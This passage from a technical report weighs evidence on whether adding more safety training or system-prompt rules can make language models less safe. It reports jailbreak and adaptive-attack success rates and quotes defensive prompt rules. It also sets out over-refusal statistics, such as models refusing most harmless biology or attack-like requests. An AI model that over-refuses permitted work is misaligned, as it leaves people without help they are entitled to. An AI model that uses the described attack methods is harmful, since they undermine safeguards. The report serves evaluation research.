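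Measurement validity means that the ASRs accurately estimate those quantities, and judge errors are one threat to it. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%.

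Badly chosen requests can also make a safety measure inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. Answering one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers the two acceptable requests is behaving properly, but the test counts each answer as a successful attack.

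A claim about a turning point is a claim about rates, so it has to meet both of these conditions. Adversarial testing that only aims to show that a weakness exists doesn't have to meet them, because one harmful response is enough to prove it.

In a series of tests on one model, the evaluator can keep the requests, the number of attempts and the definition of success the same at every level, which ensures conceptual coherence. Validity is harder to ensure because the interventions may change the judge's error rates. The definition of success can also affect the result. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The language-model judge used by Nguyen and colleagues required a specific and convincing answer. An intervention that makes harmful answers vaguer without making refusals more common could therefore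 lower the ASR under the second definition and leave it unchanged under the first.

### Over-refusal as a second outcome

A model that refuses every request scores a perfect 0% on every version of ASR, so the evaluator also needs to test harmless requests at each level.

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The harmless questions cover ten types of confusion, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. Another 200 questions are similar but unsafe, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. People sorted the responses into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance. With a safety system prompt, Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, complied with fewer unsafe questions, but its full refusals of harmless ones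 rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

XSTest is now so easy that it doesn't separate current models well. The *XSTest* entry in Stanford AIMS's catalog of AI tests covers results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process to build a much larger test. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each as five requests meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the new versions were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests in ten categories. A harder set contains about 1,000 requests that at least three leading models of the time had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful requests to detect models that answer indiscriminately.

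Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This result compares different models, so it doesn't show that adding a safeguard to one model must cause over-refusal. Particular models' refusals determined what went into the hard set, so it is likely to be harder for those models than for later ones.

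Models still over-refuse, at least in specialist fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests about biological research 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 12 requests, repeated five times. An evaluator should therefore include harmless requests from the field a new safeguard covers, since a general test could entirely miss over-refusal there.

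It is tempting to combine harm and over-refusal into one score, but the weights can then create a turning point. In this invented example, the scores in the last two columns are penalties, so lower is better:

| Interventions | ASR | Over-refusal | ASR plus over-refusal | ASR plus a tenth of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2% | 24 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 4% | 16 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 9% | 8% | 17 | 9.8 |
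| 4 | 8% | 20% | 28 | 10.0 |

When attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal have equal weight, the combined score starts to worsen after two interventions. If over-refusal counts for a tenth as much, the score starts to worsen after three. ASR alone never worsens. A developer may reasonably decide that the fourth intervention isn't worth the additional over-refusal, but that doesn't mean the intervention makes the model more dangerous.

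### Fixed prompts and adapted attacks

Testing every level with a fixed set of prompts makes the results easy to compare and repeat. However, an intervention may block the attacks in the set and little else. Luo and Han found that three well-known attacks in which the model plays a character never succeeded on GPT-4o, although plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time. They suggest that safety training had targeted those characters. Given 36 tries, an attack that disguises the request succeeded 98% of the time on the same model.

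A fixed attack may also fail because it was designed for a different model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) sampled responses from 20 open models to 10,329 attack prompts, ten per prompt. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two had similar internal representations of ordinary prompts. Safety training may make a model less like the one an attack was designed for, so part of a fall in attack success rate could reflect this mismatch rather than lasting protection.

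Adapted attacks address this by letting the attacker revise the prompt in response to the system under test. *DARWIN* (2026) reports success rates on a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranging from under 2% for an older automated attack to nearly 80% for its own evolving attack.

However, adapted attacks are harder to compare across levels of safeguards, because the tester may work harder on the system with more safeguards, which can raise its attack success rate. The attacker should therefore have the same method, number of queries and access at every level. A separate judge should grade the final responses, since the attack may have been tuned to exploit the mistakes of the judge that guided it.

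Testing with both fixed prompts and adapted attacks is more informative than using either alone. If an intervention cuts the attack success rate on fixed prompts but not under adapted attacks, it probably blocks only familiar prompts. If the rate rises only under adapted attacks, the intervention may have created a weakness that the fixed prompts don't cover.

### What to report at every level

The evaluator should keep the model version, requests, temperature and judge the same throughout, and save every response so that others can regrade it. People should label a random sample from each level, including responses that the judge considered harmless, because otherwise the evaluator can't estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed. About 200 responses per level that people consider harmless would usually be enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 10%. Estimating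 the true-positive rate also requires enough harmful responses, which become rarer as the system gets safer.

| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Average ASR on fixed prompts | Separately for plain requests and each kind of attack, with confidence intervals |
| ASR for any of N attempts | At several values of N chosen beforehand, such as 1, 10 and 100 |
| ASR under adapted attacks | With the same method and query budget at every level |
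| Non-refusal rate | Beside the ASR, with partial answers counted separately |
| Over-refusal | On harmless requests, including some from the field that the new safeguard covers |
| Judge error | True-positive and false-positive rates against human labels from that level |
| Variation by chance | Across sampling seeds, and across training seeds if the intervention involves training |

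## Adding more safety training to the same model

Developers can strengthen safety training by using more of the same kind or by adding another kind. Only the second increases the number of interventions. In most experiments that increase the amount of one kind, harm falls quickly and then levels off, while over-refusal often grows. Fewer experiments add another kind, and their results depend heavily on the model and the order of training.

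### More examples of the same kind

In an early experiment for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. It scored their responses with reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. With more safety data, the average safety score improved and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score barely changed. False refusals became more common, but even the model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

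*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer safety examples, adding between 100 and 2,000 to 20,000 general instructions and training three small open models on the mixture. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The often-repeated figure that about 3% safety data is enough comes from this paper. The models did no worse on tests of general ability. But with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

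Bias in the scoring model that Bianchi and colleagues used could have produced part of this result. They had trained it only on conversations in which people tried to elicit harm, and it often misclassified helpful answers as harmful, which favors models that refuse more. They therefore trained another scoring model on data that also included ordinary helpful answers, and found the same pattern. They tested direct requests rather than attacks and used at most 2,000 safety examples, so harm could still rise under attack or with more examples.

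In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) varied the number and mix of safety-related requests used in reinforcement learning. A language model checked each response against written rules, such as that a refusal shouldn't be judgmental, and training rewarded responses that followed them. Training on more safety-related requests made the model's responses safer and slightly increased over-refusal. Raising the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer also increased both safety and over-refusal, and this effect was clearer.

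The content of safety data can matter far more than its amount. Mu and colleagues also trained a model on responses that people had rated for safety, and the first version refused every harmless request in the test, even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a harmless request was bad. The team fixed this without adding more data by replacing some of the poor responses with refusals.

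Even after this fix, the two methods gave different results on the same set of safety-related training requests. People graded the responses of the largest models as follows:

| Safety training | Unsafe responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human-rated responses | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

### Larger doses on newer models

More recent work has used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to favor the better one. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied further DPO to four open models whose developers had already used it. For each model, they collected harmful requests that it had answered unsafely and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one. They then tested the models on topics and attacks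 left out of the training. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10 to 30 percentage points and did not start to rise again in any of the four models.

| Model | ASR as the dose rose | Refusal of harmless requests on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fell mostly within the first 2,000 examples | Stable at first, but up to 35% on the full set and 70% on the hard set with 50,000 examples |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Fell mostly within the first 2,000 examples | Above 20% on both sets with almost 4,000 examples |
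| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fell roughly in proportion to the dose | Stable |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Fell mostly within the first 2,000 examples | Stable, even with 100,000 examples |

The same amount of safety training can therefore be excessive for one model and harmless for another. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the developers' technical reports for the difference between the Llama and Qwen families. Within the Llama family, Meta's 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the larger 70B model to reach comparable safety, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

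The results for the largest doses are harder to interpret. To reach 10,000 examples or more, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added data from other collections, so the content changed along with the amount. They also identified refusals by searching for keywords. Their main ASR curves stop at about 6,000 examples, so the experiment provides much less evidence about how very large doses affected harm than about how they affected over-refusal.

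Training only on attacks can make a model refuse most harmless requests that resemble attacks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training cut an 8B model's attack success rate from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%, but raised its refusal rate on these harmless requests from 20–22% to 74–84%. A 3B model refused 90–94% of them. A control model trained with the same amount of computation showed at most a sixth of the increase in refusals, so the attack data must have caused most of it.

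A likely reason is that harmful and harmless requests share words and phrasing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training links this shared language to refusal, so suppressing harmful answers more strongly also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. If so, better examples should weaken the link, and two experiments suggest that they do.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is unsafe, and on both, using 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. Training on explanations alone produced the fewest false refusals at every size. In a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) kept the safety portion of the data but raised the share of examples in which the model reflects on safety before answering, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. False refusals fell consistently,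 while safety and general performance stayed the same.

In *DataRx* (2026), researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on math problems, which can erode safety training even though they are harmless. They mixed in different amounts of safety data to counter this. A small amount of one safety dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced the average attack success rate (ASR), but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model learned those patterns too narrowly. Over-refusal generally increased as safety improved.

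Of these dose experiments, this one comes closest to showing that too much safety training backfires. However, the effect appeared only in some cases with one dataset, and the explanation is conjecture. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between training seeds, so the result also needs repeated runs. Even if those runs confirm it, the result concerns the amount of safety training rather than the number of interventions.

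### Safety data during pretraining

All the experiments so far added safety data late in training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead changed the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then gave all of them the same later training, which included examples of refusals. They then trained the models on math problems and measured the ASR.

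| Pretraining data | ASR after math training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational text about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

This ladder could reveal a turning point, provided each type of data counts as a separate intervention. Harm rises with the first change and falls with every later one, which is the opposite of what the polypharmacy hypothesis predicts. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. If so, the harm comes from filtering itself rather than from the accumulation of safeguards. Like any single ladder, this one tests the interventions in only one order.

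Maini and colleagues brought the ASR down to about 8% by also inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with danger. They tested only three insertion rates, 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest ASR. When they used the markers only in later training, the ASR after math training was about 30%.

The measured benefit of safer pretraining depended on when the models were tested. Before the math training, every model had an ASR close to zero, so testing them only then would have suggested that safer pretraining added almost nothing. The advantage appeared only after the math training had undone some of the safety training that followed pretraining. In a test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained models refused no more often than the others, although the paper's introduction mentions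 a modest loss of helpfulness.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety data started. Their models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, began with only safe text and switched to the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model that never switched was the least safe. The differences were largest after training on math problems, when switching at 20% gave the best result.

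The best starting time changed when the researchers added another safeguard, SafeBeam, which uses the markers from pretraining to discard possible continuations that seem likely to lead to unsafe text. With SafeBeam, starting the safety data at the very beginning usually worked best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant. But starts at 20% and 60% did better in a test with attacks optimized against each model. Earlier starts slightly reduced over-refusal with ordinary generation but slightly increased it with SafeBeam.

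Timing is hard to separate from the amount of safety data in this experiment. Training covered 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so adding safety data only after 60% of training left 240 billion tokens for training with it. Unless safety data made up a larger share of those tokens, the model also received less of it than a model with an earlier start.

### Adding a different kind of safety training

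In a rare test of two kinds of training aimed at the same risk, Mu and colleagues added their rule-based rewards to models already trained on human safety ratings. When those ratings were outdated, adding the rewards made the model safer and cut over-refusal by about 10 percentage points.

When the original ratings were current, the added safety training cut over-refusal by 16 points, but unsafe responses seem to have risen from 0.7% to 3.8%. The unsafe rates come from an appendix table that appears to swap two column labels for this pair of models, so they are correct only if the columns are read to match the paper's text. The rules also penalize refusals of harmless requests, which probably made an overcautious model more willing to answer requests of every kind. An evaluator who measured only harm would conclude that the added training had made the model less safe, and would miss that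 the loss of safety was small compared with the gain in usefulness.

Meng and colleagues tested many more combinations, but always paired defenses against different risks. They used two defenses for each of three risks:

| Risk | Defenses | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO, and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains the model to respond safely when its input has been disturbed | ASR on 404 harmful requests |
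| Privacy | Negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of them | How much of a memorized answer the model can still reproduce |
| Fairness | Unbias, which trains the model to unlearn stereotypes, and task-vector editing (TV), which subtracts a bias-related change from the model's parameters | How far the model's preference for or against stereotypes is from an even balance |

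The researchers applied each of the six defenses first, then followed it with each of the four that address a different risk. They tested these 24 ordered pairs on six models, for a total of 144 results. The models were small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before applying any defense, the researchers trained each model on facts about invented authors so that the privacy defenses would have specific information to remove.

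To measure how much of the first defense's benefit survived, Meng and colleagues defined the Relative Regression Rate (RRR). If R₀ is the first risk before any defense, R₁ is the same risk after the first defense and R₂ is the risk after both, then

RRR = (R₂ − R₁) ÷ (R₀ − R₁)

An RRR of 0 means the second defense left the first one's benefit intact, and an RRR of 1 means it eliminated that benefit. A negative value means the second defense reduced the first risk further. The researchers call a result a defense conflict if the second defense reduces its own target risk but increases the risk that the first defense had reduced.

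On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO lowered the ASR from 0.6535 to 0.4670. NPO then raised it to 0.5095, while cutting the privacy risk from 0.7012 to 0.0562. The RRR is

(0.5095 − 0.4670) ÷ (0.6535 − 0.4670) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.1865 = 0.228

NPO therefore reversed 22.8% of the safety benefit from DPO. The model was still safer than it had been with neither defense.

The same pair in the same order had very different effects on two Gemma models:

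| Model | ASR with no defense | After DPO | After DPO and then NPO | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.5685 | 0.4051 | 0.5190 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.6592 | 0.2673 | 0.1444 | −0.314 |

NPO reversed most of the safety benefit on Gemma 2 2B but increased it on Gemma 7B. The two models differ in generation as well as size, so these results don't establish that conflicts between defenses are weaker in larger models. A developer who knew only that the second defense was for privacy couldn't have predicted either result.

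### How common and how serious the conflicts were

Of the 144 results, 57 were conflicts. The earlier defense was for fairness in 30 of them, safety in 18, and privacy in nine. CAT weakened the earlier protection in all 12 cases where it followed a fairness defense.

In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the second defense reversed less than a tenth of the first one's benefit. The RRR ranged from 0.0004 to 0.798, so the first risk never returned to its original level.

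The 48 results in which a safety defense came first are the most relevant to whether more interventions make a model more harmful. After the second defense was added, the ASR rose in 18 cases and fell in 30. The published scores fell by about 2.8 percentage points on average, so adding a privacy or fairness defense usually made these models somewhat safer, even though neither defense was meant to do so.

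Some serious failures don't show in the average, and the RRR can understate them. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAT had cut the ASR to 0.6%, and TV then raised it to 28.7%. The RRR was only 0.417 because CAT had reduced the ASR so much. The RRR of 0.697 on Gemma 2 2B looks worse, but the ASR rose by 11 points there, less than half as much as on Qwen. Evaluators should therefore report the change in the ASR alongside the RRR.

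Reversing the order can matter even more than adding the defense. The published scores for Llama 3.2 1B allow a comparison of DPO and NPO alone, together and in both orders:

| Training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Neither | 65.4% |
| DPO only | 46.7% |
| NPO only | 54.2% |
| Both, if their separate effects simply added up | 35.6% |
| DPO, then NPO | 51.0% |
| NPO, then DPO | 25.9% |

When DPO was applied first, the attack success rate was 15.4 points higher than the separate effects would predict, which is a harmful interaction. When NPO was applied first, the rate was almost 10 points lower than predicted.

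A conflict also doesn't mean that the developer chose the worse order. When RMU followed DPO on the same Llama model, it reversed 31% of DPO's safety benefit. Applying DPO after RMU caused no conflict and slightly reduced the privacy risk further. Yet the model's final ASR was 52.5% with RMU last and 55.5% with DPO last. The RRR describes only the change in the first defense's benefit, so a developer choosing between two orders needs to compare the finished models.

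Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they say the 57 conflicts describe these runs and are not an estimate of how often conflicts occur. The rise of about four points on Llama 3.2 1B is smaller than the nine-point difference that Fraser and colleagues saw between training seeds, and it might not appear in another run. The models are also far smaller and older than today's leading ones. General ability was mostly stable, so the second defense probably had not simply damaged the whole model.

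A conflict between two interventions does not necessarily mean that total harm rose. On Llama 3.2 1B, NPO made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests but removed most of the private information it had memorized. Whether that was a net improvement depends on how much each risk matters in the product. The experiment did not test DPO and CAT together, so it can't show whether a second safety defense would strengthen or undermine the first.

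### Why a later defense can weaken an earlier one

Meng and colleagues propose that the later training sometimes reverses changes inside the model that the earlier protection relied on. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each representing the text as a long list of numbers called activations. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones to get a "risk direction". They kept only directions that affected the model's behavior. For safety, this meant that moving the activations along the direction made the model more inclined to comply than to refuse. They found similar directions for privacy and fairness.

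They then examined 11 of the 144 results in detail. To find out which layers a defense relied on, they undid its effect along the risk direction, one layer at a time, and left everything else unchanged. If the risk increased, the defense must have depended partly on the change at that layer.

The next step was to check whether the later defense pushed the activations back. For each test input and layer, let a be the shift along the risk direction caused by the first defense, and b the shift caused by the second. The researchers added up the results over all inputs and, in all but one case, over the layers that both defenses relied on:

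RDC = Σ ab ÷ Σ a²

Representational Directional Compatibility (RDC) is negative when the second defense mostly pushes against the first and positive when it mostly pushes the same way. RDC was negative in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was −1.687 for DPO followed by RMU and 0.389 for the reverse order.

However, the size of the RDC did not reliably indicate how much damage occurred. DPO followed by NPO on Gemma 2 2B had an RDC of only −0.050, although NPO reversed 70% of the safety benefit. NPO followed by CAT on Qwen 2.5 7B had an RDC of −1.322, but CAT reversed only 4.5% of the privacy benefit. Other changes inside the model must matter too. In one of the 11 cases, the two defenses didn't rely on any of the same layers, so the researchers used the layers that supported the first defense instead. They had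 also selected the cases, so the perfect match between the sign of the RDC and the outcome may not hold for the other 133.

If reversing the first defense's changes causes the conflicts, preventing the reversal should reduce them. Meng and colleagues tested this with Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR). During the second round of training, CTDR adds a penalty when the activations move back along the first defense's risk direction. It doesn't penalize movements that reinforce the first defense, so the second defense can still change the model in other ways.

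They tried CTDR on six of the conflicts they had already analyzed, and the RRR fell to zero or below in every one. The second defense kept at least 96.9% of its benefit. For DPO followed by NPO on Llama 3.2 1B, the RRR fell from 0.228 to −0.434, so the model ended up safer than after DPO alone. These results are stronger evidence for the proposed cause than the RDC, because the researchers intervened instead of only observing a correlation. But the penalty might also help by limiting disruptive changes in general, which is how they explain why it worked in the case with no shared layers.

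CTDR requires access to the model's activations before and after the first defense, and examples of the risk that defense addressed. A developer who keeps these can use CTDR when adding a later defense, but a customer who can reach the model only through a chat site or an API can't.

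## Adding safety rules to the system prompt

Customers who can't retrain a model can still change its system prompt, so safety rules are the easiest intervention to add. This report counts all the rules in one system prompt as a single intervention, which makes a longer list a larger dose of the same intervention. But many claims that safeguards backfire come from experiments with system prompts, and if adding safeguards ever starts to make a model less safe, someone who counts each rule separately would expect to see it here.

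A language model chooses each word of its response using all the text before it, including the system prompt. A rule against helping with malware therefore makes the model more likely to refuse when someone asks for malware. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, but no separate program enforces this. The model processes each rule along with the request and every other rule, so adding a tenth rule may weaken the effect of the other nine. A rule can also introduce a topic that the request didn't mention. If a user asks a vague question and the system prompt lists six kinds of dangerous answer, the model also uses that list when it writes its response.

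### More refusals without better judgment

A model that refuses more harmful requests after a change to its system prompt may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

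d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompt, including some that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, to answer directly or to ask for clarification. Each family came in three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. They tested ten open models on 850 requests, but tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30.

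The prompt affected c much more than d′. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that told the model to answer and 0.302 with prompts that told it to refuse, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. The differences in d′ were small and varied between models. The average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that told the model to answer, significantly higher than with two of the more cautious prompt families.

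If d′ stays at 2.4, this change in c raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for safe ones. More detailed prompts similarly made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′. These results don't suggest a turning point in harm, although they measure refusals rather than harmful responses.

Safety prompts also tend to help in tests of harmful requests. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt lowered a Qwen 3.5 model's compliance with reworded harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0% on average. For requests that tried to persuade the model with logical arguments, compliance fell from 59.3% to 46.2%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model pieces together scattered fragments. A safety prompt made all three models tested substantially safer, but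 its effects on legitimate requests varied.

### Instructions that do harm alone

Some instructions seem to make models worse. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested seven models with an instruction to verify facts against a context that contained false claims. Six became more likely to adopt the claims, and the error rate of a Mistral model rose from 30.3% to 71.2%. The proposed explanation is that the models had no outside source to check, so they gave more credence to the context.

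*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested five prompting strategies on small models given conflicting evidence. One strategy cut the rate of dangerous answers by nearly half on Qwen 2.5 7B, but all five raised it on Llama 3 8B. Every strategy made the models more likely to acknowledge the conflict, so acknowledging it evidently did not make Llama's answers safer. On Mistral 7B, another strategy also appeared to increase dangerous answers, but the increase disappeared when people labeled the responses.

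These experiments concern false or conflicting information, not attempts to obtain dangerous help. They also test each instruction alone, so they can't show whether adding more instructions does harm.

### How many rules a model can follow

The idea that rules compete for the model's attention has better support. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring the model to write specific text. The pass rates of GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and three other models approached zero as the number of rules grew, although nobody was attacking the models and none of the instructions conflicted. The real system prompts the researchers collected averaged 5.1 such rules.

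Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a larger test on newer models. Each model wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs or words to include or avoid. The table shows how often a response followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
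| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline occurs simply because more rules give a model more chances to break one. If Sonnet 5 broke rules independently, its score with 10 rules would mean it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of responses, but it did so in only 23.8%, so the rules must have interfered with one another. Part of the reason may be that the essays had a limited length, which made it harder to fit in all the required words.

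Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku but fell by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. The move made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

These scores can't be read as harm rates, because a response that breaks one rule out of 80 may only contain a forbidden exclamation mark. Adding rules can also increase total protection even if each rule becomes less effective. If each rule covers a different danger, going from 10 rules to 20 doubles the number of dangers covered, so total protection falls only if the average rule loses more than half its effect. In an invented example, each rule prevents 30 harmful responses when there are 10 rules, 20 when there are 20, and 8 when there are 40. The totals are 300, 400 and 320, so protection peaks somewhere between 10 and 40 rules.

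A loss that large seems unlikely at the usual length of a system prompt, at least for simple rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how reliably GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could apply rules for replacing one word with another. From 642,430 opportunities to apply a rule, the paper estimated that the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19. The limit for safety rules could be much lower, because they are harder to apply than word replacements and attackers try to get around them.

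### Every combination of four rules

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested safety rules under attack by adding every combination of four short passages to the system prompt of Mistral 7B. One passage told the model to reject attempts to bypass its safety rules, another to reject role-play as an unsafe system, and a third not to produce malware. The fourth described how to refuse harmful coding requests. Abdulkadir also varied an output filter, but the results below are for the 16 combinations without one, each tested on the same 50 malware requests.

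| Passages in the prompt | Combinations | Average ASR on malware requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 49.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 49.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 52.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 50.0% |

The average hardly changes. But an evaluator who had tested only one sequence of additions could have reported almost any pattern. Here are the results for one sequence and for its exact reverse:

| Passages in the prompt | Role-play, malware ban, coding refusals, bypass | Bypass, coding refusals, malware ban, role-play |
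|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 46% | 56% |
| 3 | 44% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

In the left-hand sequence, the ASR falls through the first three passages and rises with the fourth, while in the right-hand sequence it rises until the fourth passage brings it down. Both sequences start and end with the same prompts. Neither pattern is strong evidence of anything, because each response accounts for two percentage points and the rise with the fourth passage on the left comes from three extra responses.

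The judge was also poor. With no safety passages in the prompt, it flagged 42% of responses to harmless requests as harmful, close to the 48% it flagged for malware requests. On a separate set of 50 well-known jailbreaks, the attack success rate was between 96% and 100% for every combination without a filter, so even the passages written for such attacks had almost no effect.

### Longer prompts in a red-teaming contest

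A much larger dataset comes from a contest in which 247 participants wrote prompts to attack or defend models, over 29,084 matches. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, analyzed more than 1,000 cases in which a participant lengthened a prompt. The median change in score was zero, but the score fell severely in 11–17% of cases. In the worst cases, the prompt lost more than half of its potential score.

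According to the abstract, adding rules to prompts "often makes them worse". A median of zero is weak support for this, because it could mean that most additions did nothing or that gains were about as common as losses. The abstract also doesn't report how often an expansion raised a score by an amount similar to the collapses, or how often scores collapsed when the prompt hadn't changed. If scores also collapsed for 12% of unchanged prompts over the same period, the expansions might have done no harm.

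The abstract also gives no formula for the score, so a loss of half the potential score can't be converted into a number of harmful responses. A contest score can depend on the opponents as well as the defense. If attackers improve during the contest, a defense will lose more matches even if its author doesn't change it. The analysis measures added text, which may include examples or explanations as well as rules.

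Participants also chose when to lengthen their prompts, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone on a losing streak may add text, and if the losses were partly bad luck, the score will tend to recover anyway, making the addition look useful. If someone adds text after a lucky run, the score will tend to fall, making the addition look harmful. Participants may also add rules in response to stronger attacks, and those attacks may then lower the score. To remove this bias, the organizers would have to choose at random which prompts to lengthen and replay both versions against the same opponents.

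Even taken at face value, the non-monotonic pattern doesn't match what the polypharmacy hypothesis predicts. Among defenses, expanding medium-length prompts led to the worst outcomes. If too many rules were the problem, expanding the longest prompts should have done the most damage. Among attacks, losses shrank with moderate expansions and jumped with large ones, but this doesn't test the hypothesis because lengthening an attack prompt doesn't add a safeguard.

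### The five-rule prompt and the retraction

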